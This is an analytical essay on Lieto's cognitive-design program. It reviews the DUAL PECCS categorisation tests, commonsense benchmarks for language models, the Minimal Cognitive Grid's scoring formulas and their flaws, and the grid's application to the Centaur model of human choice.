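In *A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System Integrating Heterogeneous Proxytypes* (2015), Lieto, Radicioni and Rho tested the first version of their system on 90 riddles. The 2016 paper extended the test to 112. Half of the riddles called for a prototype and half for an exemplar. For example, "The big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes" should lead to the prototype of a tiger, and the same sentence with white fur should lead to the white tiger, an exemplar. The team ran each set twice, once from the raw sentences and once with the features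 entered by hand, to separate errors in extracting features from errors in categorising.

| Test | Right category | Right category and right representation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 riddles, features entered by hand | 86 (95.6%) | 74 (82.2%) |
| 90 riddles, raw sentences | 77 (85.6%) | 58 (64.4%) |
| 112 riddles, features entered by hand | 100 (89.3%) | 79 (70.5%) |
| 112 riddles, raw sentences | 87 (77.7%) | 62 (55.4%) |

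The percentages in the last column are lower than the published ones because those cover only the riddles for which the program had already found the right category.

Lieto and colleagues call the results on the larger set "in line" with earlier ones, which is generous. If the program kept its score on the original 90 riddles, it got only 14 of the 22 new ones right, even with the features entered by hand. That would suggest the designers had fitted the first version rather closely to its test.

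The score of 89.3% is the rate at which the system's answers agreed with people's. Thirty volunteers from two departments at the University of Turin heard or read the riddles and named the concept as fast as they could. Ten doctoral students and researchers in computer science then learned some exemplars, such as a Siberian and a Malaysian tiger, and named both the concept and the representation that came to mind. The paper does not give the rate at which the participants agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether a typical person would have scored higher or lower. The team also recorded response times but compared only the answers, although Lieto asks in the book for a comparison of times too.

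Lieto's group later connected the program to SOAR and compared it with search engines on 111 riddles. The program found the expected category for 76.6%, compared with 66.7% for Google and 60.4% for Bing. The search engines got credit if the answer was on any of the first ten pages they returned, so the comparison was not biased against them. But a search engine was never a very good baseline for this task, and the natural one now is a language model.

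### What the mistakes suggested about people

Lieto hopes that programs like DUAL PECCS, which draw on psychology, can in turn suggest new experiments on people. He cites the program's mistakes as evidence. When the features were entered by hand, it chose the wrong representation for 21 of the 100 riddles whose category it got right, always returning an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind.

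For the riddle "The animal that eats bananas", people answered with a generic monkey, while the program answered with the roloway monkey, a West African species. The riddle mentions only food, so the program ignores everything else about the animal, and an exemplar that eats bananas is a near-perfect match. The program also has a rule favouring exemplars, which led it to choose the roloway monkey over the generic one. Lieto and his co-authors took that rule from psychology, where experiments had shown that people prefer a similar exemplar if they have one.

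They concluded that the rule needs an exception for very general descriptions, and that psychologists should study how people choose when a description could apply at several levels of abstraction. Lieto writes in the book that "this kind of result is exactly the type we look for".

It is a fair example of the method, because the rule looked complete until somebody had to program it. It is a modest discovery about people, because Rosch and her colleagues had already found in the 1970s that people normally name things at a middle level, "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair", and "monkey" fits that pattern. An even simpler explanation is that most people in Turin have probably never come across a roloway monkey and so have no exemplar to retrieve. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching people the exemplars first, then making the riddles gradually more specific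 to see when people switch. Lieto and his co-authors left that work for the future.

### Does common sense need cognitive design?

Lieto and colleagues (2017) say that both faults must be fixed for artificial agents to behave intelligently in general scenarios. Language models have since made this engineering claim much harder to defend.

Language models have no built-in separate stores for prototypes, exemplars and definitions. They learn to predict text, and they now do well on most of the older tests of common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge with Hector Levesque in 2012, co-wrote a 2023 article called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". Researchers still use the format. *WinoWhat* (2025), for example, paraphrases sentences from WinoGrande, a larger and harder set. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande* lists scores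 of 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given five examples first, and 96.1% for a model fine-tuned for the task.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On most of the commonsense tests, at least one model had scored above 80%, and the three companies had adopted no new commonsense tests after 2023. Deveci and Ataman warn that some of the test questions were probably in the training data.

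Results on newer tests are harder to explain away like this. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, about half the human average of 83.7%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, and in September 2026 Tabbit (2026) reported 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance alone could shift it by about five points either way, and it is safest to call the latest result a draw.

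A question that spread online in February 2026 makes a good counterexample. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the answer "drive" is ambiguous, since a model might simply favour driving. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the right answer. Moving a couch calls for a vehicle, for instance, and moving a lamp does not. They scored each model by

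*selectivity = P(cautious answer when it is needed) − P(cautious answer when it is not)*.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of about 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87. Nine of the ten models scored lower than the raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.88. The human score is a little inflated because Li and colleagues had used the same raters' agreement to choose the questions. Stronger models have also come out since.

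The evidence counts heavily against the claim that common sense *requires* cognitive design. A defender of Lieto could correctly reply that language models get their common sense from text that people wrote, but learning from human writing is different from building in a theory of how humans think. Cognitive design might still be useful where data are scarce. It might also be useful where someone has to check the reasoning, since a user of DUAL PECCS can see exactly why it rejects "whale".

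What such models can explain about people is a separate matter, as a study by Li and colleagues illustrates. In seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model had treated the car's presence as a requirement, it would have favoured driving at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the preference towards driving at every distance. One model answered the original question correctly only because its preference for walking was weak whatever the destination. Li and colleagues say that their conclusions concern the models' behaviour, not their internal computation.

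There is also some evidence that language models resemble people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) reports that people and weaker language models have trouble with the same questions, those that invite a reasonable inference beyond what the sentence states. Lieto values this kind of evidence, but shared mistakes do not show whether a model has anything like prototypes or exemplars.

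Researchers could test people and a language model directly by teaching both the same invented category, including one very atypical member, and then showing them something that resembles only that member. If both accepted it as part of the category, both would be behaving as the exemplar theory predicts. Researchers would still have to look inside the model, because a network can answer as if it remembered individual cases without storing any of them separately.

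## What reviewers said, and what the grid shows when it is scored

The reviews of the book were favourable, and they mostly describe its evaluation method without testing it. Paolo Petricca, in the *Rivista Internazionale di Filosofia e Psicologia* (2021), calls the book a dense and detailed map of the areas where AI and cognitive science meet. He praises its bibliography and thinks that readers without much computer science could follow the book. He also reports that Lieto judges the grid to be the most complete of the tests compared in chapter 5, and that Lieto's own program, DUAL PECCS, does very well on it. Petricca does not mention that Lieto was grading his own work by his own criteria in both cases.

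Bianchini's 2023 review in *Argumenta* is more searching. He names the book's two main contributions as the grid and the renewed case for treating AI as a cognitive discipline. Besides his objection about levels of abstraction, he suspects that modules, the separate units for memory, perception and so on that make up many cognitive architectures, are popular more because they are convenient to program than because they tell us much about the mind. He also says the strongest assumption in this kind of research is that modellers can identify the relevant constraints. He does not ask how well the grid would work if they could not, or if they disagreed about them.

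The *ACM Computing Reviews* notice (number CR147311) recommends the book to researchers and suggests using parts of it in courses on cognitive AI. The publisher's page quotes the notice with several cuts, so any criticism in the original may be missing.

The same page has endorsements from five professors, but these are advertising and should count for less than reviews. Yiannis Aloimonos calls the book "a must-read", and Péter Érdi and Erik Cambria praise it for reconnecting the study of natural and artificial minds. The other two, Peter Gärdenfors and Ron Sun, are connected to the work they praise, because DUAL PECCS uses Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces and one version of it runs inside CLARION, Sun's cognitive architecture. Gärdenfors's claim is narrower than the book's, though. He says that knowledge of natural intelligence helps particularly with systems that interact with people.

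### Turning the grid into a number

In 2026, Donvito and Lieto wrote formulas for the grid's three dimensions and used them to rank programs that handle analogies and metaphors. They took their constraints from two psychological theories.

The first is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, according to which an analogy matches relations between objects, and the objects can be quite different. For example, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. Hot coffee joined to an ice cube by a bar looks nothing like this. But someone who matches pressure with temperature, and water with heat, can infer that heat will flow along the bar to the ice.

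The theory has four constraints. Each element has at most one counterpart, and when two relations match, the things they relate must match too. People prefer connected systems of relations to isolated resemblances, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. They also apply conclusions from the familiar case to the new one, which is called inferential projection.

The categorisation theory of metaphor supplies two more. Someone who hears "My lawyer is a shark" forms a temporary category of vicious, aggressive beings and puts the lawyer in it. They then select the relevant properties and leave out others, such as having fins.

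For each constraint, a system gets *s* = 1 if it implements the mechanism and 0 if it doesn't. The structural score is the weighted sum

*S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆*,

where the weights add up to 1. Systematicity and categorisation have weights of 0.3 and the other four constraints have 0.1 each. The functional/structural ratio is then

*ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)*.

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. Since a lower ratio is better, Donvito and Lieto convert it into a score between 0 and 1 with *1 / (1 + ratio)*. This simplifies to *(S + 0.01) / 1.01*, which is almost *S* again, as they acknowledge. The ratio therefore makes differences look larger in the intermediate step but has practically no effect on the final result.

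Generality covers five areas of human ability, and a system scores 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. The average for quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language makes up half of the total, and sensory and motor ability makes up the other half. Performance match averages up to three parts: accuracy, errors and response times. If *Δ* is the average difference between the system's accuracy and people's, the accuracy part is

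*A = 1 / (1 + |Δ|)*.

The error part is 1 if the system's mistakes resemble people's on every test and 0 if they do so on none. The overall score is

*0.5 × normalised structural score + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match*.

Donvito and Lieto applied this to three specialised programs and a group of language models. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), from 1989, implements Gentner's theory. CogSketch uses SME to compare drawings. MET-CL, which Lieto developed with two colleagues, generates metaphors by combining the typical properties of two concepts, following the categorisation theory.

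The language models satisfy one constraint with a weight of 0.1, so *S* = 0.1. Their ratio is 0.9 / 0.11 = 8.18, which converts to 1 / (1 + 8.18) = 0.109. With 0.5 for generality and 0.578 for performance match, the overall score is 0.5 × 0.109 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.578 = 0.324.

| System | Structural (normalised) | Generality | Performance match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
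| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| MET-CL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

### Problems with the structural score

The language models get credit for only one constraint, inferential projection. Yet Donvito and Lieto write that language models do not implement it and only behave as if they did, which by their own rule should earn a 0. They also write that MET-CL satisfies the constraint, but they give it a 0 in their table. If the table matched the text, the language models' overall score would fall to about 0.27 and MET-CL's would rise to 0.46.

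The error therefore favours the language models, and it affects the one change of order that Donvito and Lieto report. They say that language models overtake MET-CL when all three dimensions have equal weight, but by their own figures MET-CL still leads by 0.415 to 0.396. The language models win, by 0.496 to 0.440, only if generality also counts sensory and motor ability as one area in five instead of as half the total. Even then, correcting the two verdicts on inferential projection puts MET-CL ahead by about 0.47 to 0.46.

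Donvito and Lieto call the reversal paradoxical because MET-CL has a basis in psychology and language models do not. They treat the reversal as a reason to prefer their original weights, which is circular because the scores were supposed to establish which system is more plausible. They also say the results validate the framework because they came out as expected.

They chose the constraints and weights by hand, and say that deriving the weights from data remains an open problem. They raised and lowered each constraint's weight by 30%, one at a time, and the structural ranking stayed the same. But raising the weight of categorisation by 30% leaves SME ahead of MET-CL by only 0.52 to 0.48. If MET-CL also gets its credit for inferential projection, it scores 0.56 and overtakes SME.

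The choice of theories has a larger effect. Structure-mapping has 0.6 of the total weight and categorisation has 0.4, so a program that perfectly implements only structure-mapping scores higher than one that perfectly implements only categorisation. This is the difficulty with Bianchini's assumption, because psychologists still disagree about which theory is right, yet anyone using the grid has to give each theory a numerical weight.

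The yes-or-no verdicts matter even more than the weights. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues (not the Webb who wrote the seven criteria) found that GPT-3 seemed sensitive to systematicity, but other researchers disputed their methods. Donvito and Lieto call the matter open but score it as 0. Scoring it as 1 would raise the language models' overall score to about 0.47, above MET-CL's published score.

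The evidence for the two also differs. For SME, Donvito and Lieto can point to the step in the algorithm that enforces one-to-one matching. For language models, they argue from architecture that nothing in the network's distributed representations forces matches to be one-to-one, but they also rely heavily on behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, some with scrambled alphabets. People averaged 75.3% and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. The gap suggests that GPT-4 was not applying a stable rule, but this conclusion infers mechanism from output, which Lieto warns against when the output looks human.

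### Problems with the performance score

The formula for accuracy measures closeness to people, so a system loses points for doing better than they do. SME and CogSketch solved 44 of 48 problems (about 92%) from Raven's matrices, a test in which the subject completes a pattern of shapes. The median for the best age group was 73%, which gives the programs an accuracy score of 0.845. They would have scored higher if they had failed more problems, which makes some sense in a test of resemblance. But the formula is very lenient toward systems that do worse than people. A system that got everything wrong on a test people find trivial would still score 0.5.

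Most of the gap in performance match comes from errors instead. SME and CogSketch get full marks for errors because the four problems they failed were among the six hardest for people. Donvito and Lieto report that Llama, a language model from Meta, also did worse as the matrices became more complex, "akin to human subjects", but they mark its errors as unlike people's. Llama's performance match score is 0.436. It would be about 0.94, higher than CogSketch's, if its errors had been marked as like people's. A general decline is weaker evidence of similarity than failing the same problems, but a yes-or-no scale cannot record that difference.

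When nobody has studied a system's errors on a test, its score rests on accuracy alone, so a less accurate system can score higher than a more accurate one. Flan-T5, an older Google model, chose the best story analogy 45% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people and 25% for guessing. It scores 0.711. A GPT-4 model was right 89.1% of the time on a similar test, close to the human 96%, but scores 0.468 because the available evidence about its errors counted against it. On accuracy alone, the language models would average 0.82, almost the same as CogSketch and SME.

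There was no human performance to compare MET-CL with. Seventy judges rated its output on 630 metaphors at an average of 5.99 out of 10, and Donvito and Lieto set the human level at a perfect 10. People's metaphors would probably not have received perfect marks either, so this comparison likely makes MET-CL look further from human performance than it is.

None of the systems has a score for response times, although useful evidence exists. On a set of geometric puzzles, the problems that took people longest also tended to require the most processing from SME and CogSketch, with a correlation of 0.59 in one version and 0.75 in another. The grid's formula compares only average times, so any computer that answered almost instantly would score about 0.5, whether or not it needed more processing for the problems that took people longer.

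### What newer models would change

The language models in the ranking, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are several generations old. Newer models would almost certainly be more accurate, and researchers would have to study their errors again. Newer models could not score higher on the four cognitive parts of generality, because language models already have full marks there. Better answers alone would not change the structural score either, although more stable answers would remove some of the evidence behind it.

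A new model that matched people perfectly in accuracy and errors would score 0.43 overall, slightly above MET-CL's published score and well below SME's. If it could also control a robot with human-like skill, it would score about 0.55, about the same as SME, even though it would still make analogies in the same way. Donvito and Lieto say that generality and performance should not compensate for missing mechanisms, but a weighted sum always lets them do so. A minimum structural score would have served their purpose better.

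### Centaur

Da Pelo and colleagues applied the same formulas to a more prominent system, Centaur. Its developers, who presented it in *Nature* in 2025, further trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts what people will choose, often better than models that psychologists built for a particular experiment.

Da Pelo and colleagues concentrate on one experiment, the two-step task. The player picks one of two rockets. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so slowly changes.

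Players seem to mix two strategies. A model-free player repeats whatever was followed by a reward. A model-based player works out where each rocket is likely to go:

*value of a rocket = Σ (probability of reaching a planet × value of that planet)*.

If the blue planet is worth 0.6 and the red one 0.2, the rocket that usually flies to blue is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the other is worth 0.32. When a rocket flies to its unusual planet and the player finds treasure there, the model-free player takes the same rocket again, while the model-based player switches to the other one.

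From this research Da Pelo and colleagues derive four constraints: learning step by step from feedback, model-based calculation of values, remembering earlier events during a round, and having a limited memory. The first two have a weight of one third each, and the other two one sixth each. Centaur meets only the third constraint, because the record of the game stays in its prompt. Its normalised structural score is 0.17, its generality is 0.37 and its performance match is 0.96, for an overall score of 0.42.

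The structural verdict is reasonable but open to dispute. Da Pelo and colleagues deny that Centaur learns from feedback because its parameters stay fixed during the game. A defender could reply that its predictions still change as results accumulate in the prompt, and that the relevant estimates might be in the network's temporary activity. Nobody has shown this, but if it were true, the overall score would rise to about 0.59, above the range of 0.32 to 0.51 that Da Pelo and colleagues found when they varied the weights.

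The accuracy part has a more basic flaw. It uses negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice a person made. Perfect prediction scores 0 and tossing a coin scores 0.693. Centaur scores 0.51, equivalent to giving the real choice a probability of about 60%. Since there is no "correct" human score, Da Pelo and colleagues use another fitted model's score, 0.58, as the human baseline. Centaur then loses points for predicting people better than that model. If it predicted every choice perfectly, its accuracy score would fall from 0.93 to 0.63.

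Another awkward result is that Centaur scores 0.42, slightly higher than MET-CL's 0.413, even though MET-CL has an explicit basis in psychology. The two scores use different constraints and tests, so they may not be comparable, and the grid has no thresholds yet for interpreting scores.

### The retrieval comparison

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's predictions are easy to match. They gave five general language models the rules of the game and a file to consult, then compared the models' choices with people's. Llama 4 Maverick did best with a score of 0.54 (lower is better), and the others scored between 0.55 and 0.58. All five beat a standard psychological model, which scored 0.61. Centaur was still ahead, and its lead was significant over every model except Maverick in an approximate test. In *Minimal Cognitive Grid: New Results and Applications*, Lieto (2026) nevertheless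 describes the performance as equivalent.

The main problem is that the file listed where each rocket would go and which aliens would give treasure in each round, both of which human players had to guess. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's rewards, Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the same as tossing a coin. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur can from the same information. If anything, the control makes Centaur's result look more impressive.

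Their brain-imaging comparison has a similar weakness. Centaur's developers had used the model's internal states to predict brain activity, with a correlation of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions and got average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with human recordings. But the instructions included an example of typical levels. Some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so a model could do well by repeating the example with small changes. They admit that this may explain part of the result and that the two sets of correlations are not comparable. They are right that a high correlation of this kind is weak evidence of a brain-like mechanism, but Centaur's developers had tested predictions from the model's internal states, not its written estimates.

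These problems do not affect the argument that prediction is not explanation, because it never depended on the experiments. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reach a similar conclusion without the grid, and describe Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They also point out that its developers toned down their claim before publication. A 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the *Nature* article uses the phrase only in its conclusion and much more cautiously. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, states its main objection in its title but describes the collection of experiments as a valuable resource for testing language models.

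Centaur's developers do not appear to have replied to Da Pelo and colleagues, but the original Centaur article contains a partial answer. The developers used Centaur's predictions to help improve a simpler model of how people choose between options. The result suggested that people combine several heuristics instead of weighing up all the evidence. So a system that explains nothing by itself can still help researchers find an explanation, but the grid does not score that contribution.

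### Who else uses the grid

Donvito and Lieto say the grid is being increasingly adopted and give three examples. One is Lieto's paper on bionic systems, and another is an article on artificial creativity by Da Pelo, his co-author on the Centaur paper. Only the third, a 2026 chapter on explanation in neuroscience by the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, comes from outside this circle. Bringsjord and his colleagues, who extended the grid to perception and non-human intelligence, are a better example of independent interest, though Lieto had drawn on Bringsjord's work when designing the grid. A more useful test would be for two groups with no stake in the result to score the same system separately and see whether they agreed.
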